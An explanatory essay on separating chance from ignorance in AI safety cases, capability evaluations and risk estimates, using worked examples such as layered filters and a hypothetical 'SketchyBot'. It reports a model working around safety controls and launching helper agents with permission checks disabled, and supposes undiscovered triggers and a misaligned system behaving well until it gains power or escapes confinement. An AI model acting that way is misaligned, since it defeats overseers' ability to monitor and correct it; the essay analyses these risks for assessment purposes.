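# Separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty in AI safety cases and risk estimates

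## Chance, ignorance and what a risk claim says

Uncertainty about whether an AI system will cause harm has two sources. One is chance, because the system behaves differently from one occasion to the next and nobody can predict which occasion will go badly. The other is ignorance of a fact about the system that would settle the question. Risk analysts call these aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. AI developers, and the researchers and officials who check their work, often express both with a single percentage or a single word such as "low", although the two require different evidence.

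Suppose an engineer gives each of two AI systems a 1% chance of causing a serious failure on its next task. She knows the first system well. Over a long history, it has failed on 1 task in 100, with no pattern that anyone can find. The second system is new, and she believes it either has a flaw that makes it fail on every task or will never fail. She thinks the chance that it has the flaw is 1%.

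If each system is given 1,000 tasks, the erratic one will fail about ten times, and fewer than two failures or more than twenty would be surprising. The all-or-nothing one will fail every task or none. Her expected number of failures is ten in both cases, which is why the same percentage fits both.

A single trial also separates the two systems. If the all-or-nothing system completes one task, the engineer can drop her estimate from 1% to zero, and if it fails she should raise it to 100%. One more task hardly changes her estimate for the erratic system, because she already has a long record for it. The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of tasks for the erratic system but not for the all-or-nothing one, because the same unknown fact determines the outcome of all its tasks. Such shared ignorance makes several probabilities too low together or too high together, so it matters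 a good deal when a claim has a large exposure, meaning the number of tasks, hours or copies over which it must hold. The engineer hopes the all-or-nothing system has fault-freeness, meaning that it contains no fault of the relevant kind, so the matching failure never occurs however long it runs.

### A rate and a belief about a rate

Aleatory, or irreducible, uncertainty is the chance variation that remains even when an analyst knows everything in the chosen model of a situation. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or better understanding could reduce. The same uncertainty may count as chance in one model and ignorance in another, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes.

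An appendix to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detector that sometimes raises false alarms. Analysts may have a good estimate of how often false alarms occur and still be unable to tell whether one will occur today. They may also be unsure of the frequency, and experiments can help reduce that uncertainty.

That frequency is a rate. A failure rate is likewise the long-run share of tasks a system fails, or its number of failures per hour, in a stated environment. It doesn't depend on whether anyone has measured it, but an engineer's belief about it can be precise or vague.

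Coin tosses show the difference between chance and ignorance. Let r be the share of heads in a very long run of tosses. A gambler who knows that a coin is fair knows that r is 0.5, so she gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss. She also gives heads a 50% chance for a bent coin if she knows so little about it that every value of r from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, her estimate stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to 11/12, or about 92%, for the bent one. The new estimate comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of heads and two to the count of tosses before dividing.

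Her answer for the next toss is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by how strongly she believes in it:

chance on the next trial = sum of (belief in rate r × r)

For the erratic system, all the belief is on a rate of 0.01, so the average is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. For the all-or-nothing system, the belief is split between rates of 0 and 1, so the average is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Averaging discards the spread of belief across possible rates, which represents ignorance about the true rate.

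One remedy is to report a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator could put the chance of inaccurate output between 25% and 50% instead of at 40%. This works well for a vague belief about a rate somewhere in the middle, but badly for the all-or-nothing system. There the range would have to run from 0% to 100%, which does not show that the engineer finds 0% 99 times more credible than 100%.

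Some analysts think probability is the wrong tool for ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But only one face in six is certain to have a star, and as many as four in six could, because the three unseen faces might all have one. Lohn wants analysts to report the one in six and the four in six as well, under the names Belief and Plausibility. The National Academies take the more traditional view that Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief, can handle both kinds of uncertainty. It plainly can for the coin and the two systems. Lohn's objection is stronger where nobody has good grounds for spreading belief over the possible rates in any particular way, and he thinks AI catastrophe is such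 a case.

### Why a model with fixed weights gives varied answers

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, produces its output partly by chance. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An early draw can change everything after it. Suppose that, for some harmful request, the model assigns a probability of 99.9% to a word that opens a refusal and 0.1% to a word that opens a helpful answer. Someone who sends that request a thousand times should expect about one helpful answer.

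Developers can turn off the random draw and always take the most probable word, so that the same prompt gives much the same answer every time. Failures would still look random to an observer, because people send different prompts. Suppose a model fails on every request with a certain odd feature and on no others. If 1 request in 100 has the feature, the model fails 1% of the time, even with no random draw. The same weights would give a different failure rate if users included the feature more or less often. Engineers therefore tie a failure rate to an operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and situations that a system meets in real use, with their frequencies. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on one task picked at random from that mix.

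The words a model produces on its next run are a matter of chance, and for most purposes so is the next request it receives. But its weights already determine how it would behave in a situation no tester has tried, even though people don't know what that behavior is.

### Safety cases, capability evaluations and risk estimates

Claims about AI risk mostly reach the public in one of three forms, and each mixes chance and ignorance in its own way.

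A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of what a safety case could look like for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A safety case needs objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. Reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them.

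In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, the developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The objective is to keep the probability of its causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ per year. Read literally, "per year" makes this a statement about chance, meaning fewer than one such event in ten million years of operation. The ignorance is about whether the model really lacks the abilities it would need. If it has one that the testers missed, the true rate could be thousands of times higher. Buhl and colleagues address this uncertainty separately from the number, by asking developers to explain how confident they are in each claim. A specific reason to doubt a claim or its evidence, such as testers giving up too early, is called a defeater.

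Much of the evidence in such a case comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. These evaluations depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance or the behaviour of interest. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives a typical verdict. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It added, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty."

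Nearly all of that uncertainty is ignorance, because the model's abilities do not change from day to day but the company is unsure what they are. Chance affects the test scores. A model that solves a problem on six attempts in ten will score a little differently next time. More attempts reduce this variation, but they do not reduce systematic error, which all runs of a test share. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company nevertheless called the result inconclusive, in part because the targets were simulated people, and adding more simulated people would not resolve that doubt.

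A risk estimate attaches a likelihood and a severity to a path from hazard to harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to such an estimate but cannot replace it, because they leave out factors such as attackers' behaviour. In one study that Lohn cites, for example, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) put the likelihood of AI-induced extinction by 2100 at 0.0038. This figure cannot be an observed frequency, because the century happens only once. Chance will play some part in the outcome, but most of the uncertainty in the figure must be doubt about how AI will develop and what people will do about it. In another study that Lohn cites, a sceptical group put the likelihood of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group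 put it at 0.25, a 250-fold gap that would not arise if both groups were counting the same observed events.

Some estimates keep chance and ignorance separate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a curve for each of nine scenarios, showing how plausible experts find different values of the mean annual risk. Using the mean averages out chance, and the width of the curve represents the experts' ignorance. In almost every scenario, the curve widens as the assumed AI capability rises.

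### Telling the two apart in ordinary wording

Most published claims come without a curve, so readers have to judge from the wording whether a claim expresses ignorance or chance. In *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, Fox and Ulkumen (2011) report that people tend to express ignorance with phrases like "I am 90% sure" and chance with phrases like "I think there's a 90% chance". They open with the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Barack Obama called bin Laden's presence there "a 55/45 situation", but this uncertainty was ignorance, since bin Laden was either in the building or not. Obama also worried that something would go wrong in the operation. That was a matter of chance, since the raid might have succeeded on some nights and failed on others.

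Safety documents do not keep to this usage. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means aims or behaviour that the developers did not intend. The claim is about models that Anthropic has already trained, which either have this property or lack it. "We are fairly sure that they lack it" would have been plainer than "unlikely", which sounds like chance.

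A single summary can contain both kinds of claim. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that its monitoring caught the model working around safety controls, or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). That is a rate, and monitoring more completions could make it more precise. The percentage does not cover what the monitors missed, and how much they missed is a matter of ignorance. In the same summary, the company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to "our increased uncertainty" after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

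On the company's own explanation, then, the new word reflects what its staff had learned about the limits of their knowledge. It need not mean that the models had begun to misbehave more often, though this is hard to tell from the headline of Axios's (2026) article on the August report, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. New evidence can reasonably make an assessor less sure. The National Academies warn that further information can increase uncertainty by uncovering sources of it that nobody had recognised.

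### Two practical questions

For anyone who has to act on such claims, the distinction is mainly about when more test runs help and when more understanding is needed.

If the engineer did not know how often the erratic system fails, she could estimate the rate by running it more times and counting the failures. One run is enough to reveal the all-or-nothing system's flaw, but only because that flaw shows on every task. If the flaw acted only under a condition that her tests never included, she could collect a million clean runs, and this failure-free evidence (a record with no observed failures) would look the same whether or not the flaw was there. To reduce her uncertainty about the flaw, she would have to create the missing condition, or learn enough about the model's workings and training to judge whether such a flaw could have arisen.

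Developers' understanding of their system is harder to check than a test score. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood their system. They think this may no longer hold, because developers work under time pressure and AI can now produce coherent-looking documents without human understanding. The danger of mistaking such a document for understanding is greatest when the least is known about the system. When ignorance is slight, they write, direct measurements of the system can tie an argument to the facts, but when it is extreme, the argument may have to rest on structure and theory.

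## Where the line between the two kinds falls

Structural engineers have to decide whether to treat each uncertain quantity in a calculation as chance (aleatory) or ignorance (epistemic). *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) offers a simple test. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if she sees none. The classification therefore depends on the model and its purpose. For example, uncertainty about the strength of a steel beam is aleatory for an engineer designing a bridge from a catalogue, but epistemic for a colleague who inspects the finished bridge and can cut a sample from the beam.

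Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had two reasons for keeping a label that shifts in this way. The first is that it shows which uncertainties an engineer could spend money to reduce. The second, which they thought more important, is that ignorance can make random events depend on one another. If all the beams came from one batch of doubtful steel, they may all be weak together, and an engineer who attributes the doubt to chance will miss this dependence.

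### Chance in the world or only in the model

Not everyone accepts that the line depends on the modeller. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. The best argument that chance is a feature of the world comes from quantum mechanics. On the usual reading, no amount of knowledge would let anyone predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Outside the quantum domain, though, Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) observe in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* that uncertainty is irreducible more in practice than in principle.

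The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti took the opposite view, that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge. A tossed coin obeys the laws of mechanics, and someone who measured the toss well enough could predict how it would land.

Earthquakes are hard to fit into either view. In the 1990s, two US government bodies and an electricity industry institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which wrote guidance on estimating how hard the ground might shake at sites such as nuclear power plants. The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), considers a case where seismologists have thousands of years of records for one site. Their ignorance would shrink almost to nothing, but they still could not predict how strong next year's worst shaking would be. A perfect simulation of the Earth's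 crust might predict this, but nobody can build one, so the committee treats the remaining uncertainty as chance. It admits that the division between chance and ignorance is "somewhat arbitrary" and that de Finetti may be right about what uncertainty fundamentally is.

The committee nevertheless insists on the division in practice, saying that a hazard study that does not deal appropriately with both kinds "must be considered inadequate". In one of its examples, the earthquake rate is either one per century (probability 0.4) or one per thousand years (probability 0.6). Over 100 years, the chance of no earthquake is about 37% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one. The weighted average is 69%, but the committee warns that reporting only such an average is incomplete when ignorance is large. The process it designed has lasted, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation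 Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) drew lessons from its use in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

A National Academies review panel was not persuaded that every study needs to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Its chapter, *Treatment of Uncertainty*, compares two models of earthquakes in the eastern United States. One spreads earthquakes at random over a region, and the other places them on individual faults whose number and positions are uncertain. Because seismologists know little about those faults, the two models give about the same average hazard, but far more of the uncertainty counts as ignorance in the fault model. The median and percentiles also differ between the models, so a decision based on them depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model. The panel adds that a rational person would bet the same way on a coin before the toss, when her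 uncertainty is all chance, as after the toss with the coin still covered, when it is all ignorance.

This is right for a single bet that she must place immediately, but not if she can pay to look at the coin first. The panel makes a similar exception. Suppose new research might raise the estimated hazard above a legal limit after a plant is built. Strengthening the plant would then be expensive, while a lower estimate would save little, so the owner should care now about how far the estimate could move.

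Unwin and colleagues tested whether the labels matter by calculating the pressure at which a cracked weld in a reactor's pipework would burst, then relabelling some inputs from reducible to irreducible or the reverse. They concluded that, if analysts report the two kinds separately, the lessons for decision-makers are unlikely in general to stay the same after such relabelling. Readers can therefore interpret an average without the labels, but a range or a percentile means little unless its author states which model it is based on.

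### How ignorance changes an estimate of chance

Most engineering problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. Li and colleagues give the example of wind on a building. The wind varies by chance, and engineers know that variation only from a limited record.

They give a numerical example of a structure that fails when its load exceeds its strength. Strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If the engineer knows these four figures exactly, the probability of failure is 0.0027. If she knows only that each lies within a modest range (45 to 55 for the average strength, for instance), the probability could be between about 0.00005 and 0.028. If she instead gives each figure a probability distribution with a standard deviation of 20%, the average probability of failure is 0.022, eight times the result from her best guesses, because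 unfavorable combinations raise the probability far more than favorable ones can lower it.

Li and colleagues then add five measurements each of strength and load, which reduces the spread of the estimate, relative to its average, by 63%. But the measured loads average 31, well above the expected 20, so the estimated risk rises. The 95% range for the probability of failure moves from between almost zero and 0.16 to between 0.004 and 0.24. Li and colleagues call the new range narrower, which is true of the ratio between its ends, but the distance between them is larger.

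### Why two labels are too few for machine learning

In the standard machine learning survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman equate epistemic uncertainty with the reducible part of the total. Bickford Smith and colleagues object in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the two words have taken on too many meanings. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the scatter in a model's training data, the scatter in its test data, and the doubt that would remain in its predictions after unlimited training data. These can differ, because a model that rests on false assumptions can end up confident about a random process.

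In place of the two labels, Bickford Smith and colleagues start from a decision and a loss function, which is a rule for scoring how bad each outcome would be. A person's uncertainty is the loss she expects if she takes the action that looks best to her now. Its reducible part depends on how she learns and on which data she will gather:

reducible part = expected loss now − expected loss after unlimited new data

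Each of the two systems from the opening example has a 1% chance of failing on its next task. Suppose the engineer scores a loss of 1,000 if she trusts a system with a task and it fails, and 50 if she withholds a task that it would have done properly. For either system, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 if she trusts it and 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 if she withholds the task, so she trusts both. A single test run of the all-or-nothing system would show her whether to trust it, cutting the expected loss from 10 to zero. For the erratic system, the expected loss would stay at 10 however many runs she made, because she already knows its failure rate.

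Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data an analyst can gather. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden fact determines what happens in one situation and has no influence in another. No amount of data from the second situation reveals anything about the fact, but a single observation from the first can reveal it completely. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would reduce, and ignorance that only data from a different source would reduce.

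Young's case is a problem for Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test. A modeller who can collect only the uninformative data, and sees no other way to learn the fact, would have to call her uncertainty aleatory. She might then treat the fact as varying from one occasion to the next when it is the same on all of them, which would be a serious mistake in a safety claim.

### Five uncertainties about a language model

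The words a language model samples are the easiest case, because they are a matter of chance in any single run. The model's operator could remove this uncertainty by turning off random sampling, but an ordinary user usually cannot. She can still reduce her uncertainty about how often each kind of answer appears by sending the same prompt many times.

When a large and fairly stable body of users sends prompts, which prompt comes next is also a matter of chance. The developer may not know the mix of prompts, called the operational profile, before release, but can learn it afterwards from its logs. Outside evaluators can do so only if the developer shares those logs. Treating prompts as chance works less well for attackers, because someone who has found a prompt that works will send it again on purpose, which makes past frequencies a poor guide to future ones.

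Training has a random element too. A number called the seed typically sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and another seed might have produced a model with different habits. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat the seed as one more input to an otherwise deterministic training method. For a developer choosing a training recipe, the seed makes the outcome of each training run a matter of chance. The developer could train several models and count how many turn out badly, though for the largest models this would be very expensive. For a customer using one finished model, the seed has already had its effect, but she doesn't know what that effect was. Training more models would tell her only how often the recipe goes wrong, so she or someone else has to examine her own model to learn about it.

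An undiscovered trigger, an unusual feature of a request that sets off bad behaviour, is an example of Young's third kind of ignorance. Suppose the trigger occurs in one real request in a million. A random sample of 10,000 requests then has only about a 1% chance of including it. Testers could do better by writing deliberately strange requests, and researchers with access to the weights or the training data could look for signs of a trigger there. If a trigger exists, chance determines which requests contain it. If some seeds produce a trigger and others do not, chance also determines which training runs produce one.

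Uncertainty about the next version of the model is the hardest to classify, because much about that version is not yet settled. Some of it concerns the developer's plans, and the developer could reduce that part for everyone else by publishing them. Training smaller trial models and testing the new one at intervals during training would reduce the uncertainty further. A regulator who watched a long series of releases could treat each as a random draw and count how many had serious defects. But that frequency would be a weak guide to the next version, because successive versions differ in ability and training.

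### Name the repeated trial first

These cases suggest a rule that starts by specifying which trial is supposed to repeat. Whatever varies unpredictably between trials is chance, while whatever is unknown but stays the same in all of them is ignorance. This rule does not depend on what the modeller can foresee.

| Repeated trial | Varies between trials | Same in all trials, and perhaps unknown |
|---|---|---|
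| One request to a finished model | The prompt and the words drawn | The weights, any trigger, and the mix of requests |
| One training run of a given recipe | The seed and the weights that result | The training data and method, and how often the recipe produces a trigger |
| One release in a developer's series | The recipe and the finished model | The developer's lasting habits of testing and caution |

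Reliability engineers work in a similar way. Unwin and colleagues explain a component's probability of failure on demand by imagining a large population of equivalent components, each facing many equivalent demands. The probability is the share that fail. Pumps and the demands on them both vary, but copies of an AI model have identical weights, so only the demands and the random draws vary.

The trials must also be exchangeable, which means that an analyst would assign the same probabilities if someone shuffled their order. Budnitz and colleagues describe chance as the frequency of "exchangeable" events. Requests from ordinary users over a quiet month are nearly exchangeable, but requests from attackers who learn from one another are not, nor are successive versions of a model that is becoming more capable.

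What a probability means can depend on what counts as a trial. Suppose a developer finds that one training run in a hundred produces a model with a dangerous trigger. This 1% describes chance, with each training run as a trial. A customer who receives one of these models, without knowing which, has a 1% chance of holding one with the trigger. If she does, every copy she runs will have it. She should not read the 1% as the share of her requests that will get a dangerous answer.

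## What shared ignorance does to repeated runs and layered safeguards

If a customer's model has a 1% chance of being flawed, running a hundred copies leaves her chance of having a flawed one at 1%, because the copies are either all flawed or all sound. Treating the copies as independent would wrongly raise that chance to 63%. The same assumption makes her underestimate risk if she uses one copy to check another's work and multiplies their small chances of failing, because one unknown fact, whether the model is flawed, affects both copies.

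### A 5% risk repeated for five years

An online discussion of AI risk began with an imaginary AI system called SketchyBot. The person who started the discussion had previously argued that if running one copy for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has about a 95% chance. The chance of surviving all 60 months is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The same argument seemed to apply to many copies running in parallel.

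This holds only if each month brings a separate 5% chance. The 5% could instead express uncertainty about what kind of system SketchyBot is. For example, there may be a 5% chance that it would destroy the world on its first day and a 95% chance that it is completely safe. In that case, running it for five years carries the same 5% risk as running it for a day, and running more copies adds no risk.

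Most real doubts lie between these two cases. If each run fails with a known probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this formula for a program that receives a stream of inputs. As p grows, the result climbs steeply and then levels off, which mathematicians call a concave curve. With 60 runs, raising p from 0 to 5% lifts the chance of a failure from 0 to 95%, but raising it again from 5% to 10% adds only about four points. Suppose, then, that SketchyBot's monthly risk is equally likely to be 0 or 10%. Its average is 5%, but the chance of disaster within 60 months is halfway between 0 and 99.8%, or about 50%. The same happens with any spread of belief about a rate that all the runs share:

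average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − (1 − average p)ⁿ

The two sides are equal if there is only one run or no doubt about p. Otherwise, compounding the average rate overstates the risk. These illustrative beliefs all give SketchyBot a 5% risk in its first month:

| Belief about SketchyBot | Risk over 1 month | Over 12 months | Over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly risk is certainly 5% | 5% | 46% | 95% |
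| The monthly risk is equally likely to be 0 or 10% | 5% | 36% | 50% |
| It has a 5% chance of causing disaster at once and is otherwise safe | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The error hardly matters when the exposure is small. Over two months, the half-and-half belief gives a risk of 9.5%, while compounding the average gives 9.75%.

Further doubt can also raise the estimate of someone who starts from the last row of the table. Suppose she assigns 90% probability to that row and 10% to the possibility that SketchyBot poses an independent 5% risk every month. Her estimate for one month is still 5%, but her estimate for five years rises to 14%.

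### What survival teaches

Compounding goes wrong because it ignores what people learn along the way. Take the half-and-half belief again. A month without disaster makes the 10% rate slightly less credible, so the risk for the second month is 4.7%. After 12 such months, belief in the 10% rate has fallen from 50% to 22%, and the risk for the next month is 2.2%. After 24 months it is 0.7%. Someone who multiplies 0.95 by itself 60 times leaves out all these reductions. (How low a clean record can push the estimate when many different rates are possible is a harder problem.)

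Under the all-or-nothing belief, one day without an incident is enough to conclude that the risk is zero. But if we are certain that the monthly risk is 5%, even a decade without an incident gives us no reason to change that estimate.

All this assumes that an unsafe system would probably have shown itself by now. The example came with the caveat that it might not have, because a capable system with bad aims could behave well until it had a chance to succeed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that SketchyBot is unsafe, and that an unsafe SketchyBot would have only a 1% chance of acting in any given month. Twelve quiet months then lower the chance that it is unsafe from 5% to about 4.5%. If it would never act until it gained some power that it does not yet have, the quiet months do not lower that chance at all. The table's last row would then understate the future risk, because the chance that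 SketchyBot is unsafe would still be 5% when it gained that power.

Readers of the example disagreed about when most of the danger comes. One, who keeps large computer systems running, observed that new equipment and code mostly fail when first turned on, so little of the risk remains after the start. The author still gave a lot of weight to a roughly constant risk per second of operation, since an AI system might escape its confinement or have a dangerous insight at any time. Neither pattern fits every hazard, because a fault that acts on ordinary inputs should appear early, while one that needs a rare opportunity may not.

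This affects which number an assessor should state. One reader recommended estimating the chance that a system ever becomes dangerous during its planned life, because people have better intuitions about that than about a risk per second. The author replied that the rate is still useful to someone who plans to run a risky system only briefly. Both numbers are useful, but converting between them requires an assumption about how the risks in different months depend on one another.

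### Independence without randomness

The author had first attributed the mistake to confusing ignorance with chance. Several readers replied that risks compound because they are independent, and that risks due to chance are not always independent. Suppose chance settles an AI system's values once, when someone first turns it on, and gives it good ones 95% of the time. The 5% risk of bad values is then aleatory, but it does not grow as the system runs longer. In the previous section's terms, switching on a new system is the repeated trial, and every later month of running it belongs to the same trial.

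Risks can also compound in a system with no randomness. One reader imagined a well-meaning AI system that fails on an unknown 1% of the questions anyone could ask it. Seeing whether it fails on one question, the user learns almost nothing about whether it will fail on another. To her, the failures are independent, and her chance of meeting at least one failure in 100 questions is 63%. That figure was wrong for the hundred copies of a possibly flawed model, but it is right here because each new question is a new draw.

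Her questions do have to be different. If the system is deterministic and she asks the same question 100 times, her risk stays at 1%. She also has to know that the share of bad questions is 1%. If it might be 3% or close to zero, that uncertainty applies to all her questions, and compounding the average again overstates her risk.

### Safeguards that share an unknown weakness

With repeated runs, one failure is enough to cause harm. Developers also stack safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail, and shared ignorance makes the usual calculation for stacked safeguards underestimate the risk.

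Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failure. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if the techniques always fail together. In the second case, relying on one technique with a 0.01 probability of failure would be safer.

Two layers can be dangerous together even when neither influences the other. Suppose that a developer has two filters of the same kind and that, for any given value of their failure probability p, they fail independently. She does not know p, but it is the same for both. The chance that both fail is then the average of p², and she cannot find it by squaring the average of p:

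average of p² = (average p)² + variance of p

The variance measures how widely her belief about p is spread. It is never negative, so multiplying the averages can only understate the risk.

Suppose the developer has 10% belief that p, the chance that each filter fails, is 0.5, because the filters might have a serious weakness, and 90% belief that it is 0.001. The average is 0.0509. Squaring it gives about 0.0026, but the correct probability that both filters fail is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.000001, or about 0.025, which is nearly ten times higher. The difference arises because the first filter's failure is evidence of the weakness. After that failure, the developer should raise her belief in the weakness from 10% to 98% and expect the second filter to fail about half the time.

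Adding more filters of the same kind widens the gap. With three, multiplication gives about 0.00013, but the correct figure is 0.0125. Each added filter divides the first number by about 20 and the second by only 2, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the case where every filter fails half the time.

Shared ignorance makes it more likely that trials will all succeed or all fail. This lowers the risk for a system that must succeed on every run, but raises it for layered safeguards, where harm occurs only if every layer fails.

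Nuclear engineers call the effect on safeguards the state-of-knowledge correlation, which Apostolakis and Kaplan treated in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the problem arises when analysts use one uncertain parameter to find the probabilities of two or more events. Choi writes in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (2017) that analysts have the same knowledge about each of a set of identical components, because it may come from a single pool of data. If that data makes a type of valve look more reliable than it is, every valve of that type in the plant is less reliable than the analysis assumes. This differs from a flood that disables two valves at once, because the valves are linked only through the analysts' knowledge.

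Choi warns that ignoring the correlation understates both the average risk and the uncertainty around it. The American standard for such analyses requires engineers to account for the correlation when it is significant. Many plant studies have found that it changes the total very little. Choi says this is because many different kinds of failure contribute to the total, and because data from the plant leaves fewer components dependent on the shared pool.

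AI developers can count on neither. They may have only a few layers, and they can be very uncertain about each one. If engineers put a valve's failure probability at 0.01, give or take 0.005, the correlation raises the chance that two such valves both fail by 25%. In the example of the two filters, it raised the chance almost tenfold. When a risk report multiplies several probabilities, as Anthropic's does, readers should therefore ask what the terms have in common.

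### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Layers can fail together even when the developer knows their failure rates exactly. The evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished system follows the majority output. Its proponents hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why this hope was too strong. They imagine a whole population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input, let d be the share of them whose version would fail on it, so that d measures how hard the input is. Two programmers picked at random, who never communicate, then both fail on that input with probability d². Over all the inputs that the system meets in use,

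chance that both fail = average of d² = (average d)² + variance of d

This is the same formula as for the two filters, but the average is over inputs instead of possible values of an unknown rate. The versions fail independently only if all inputs that can occur are equally hard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

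The effect can be large. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million, but in this example both fail on one in 10,000. On the hardest inputs, majority voting makes failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a single version fails on it 60% of the time and a majority of three fails 65% of the time.

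In the mid-1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, and the experimenters told them not to discuss it among themselves. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

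The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 126 cases of joint failure, a figure implied by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report.

The shared mistakes came from the geometry in the problem. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so they did not come from a single teacher or classroom.

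Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports less overlap across twenty programs. Fewer than 12% of its 61 faults showed any positive correlation, and most of the shared ones were trivial, whereas about half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small problem and did not prove N-version programming useless. It did show that nobody can assume programs will fail independently just because their programmers worked separately.

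A long test of the combined system may not reveal the dependence either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would understate the risk by a factor of about 1,000.

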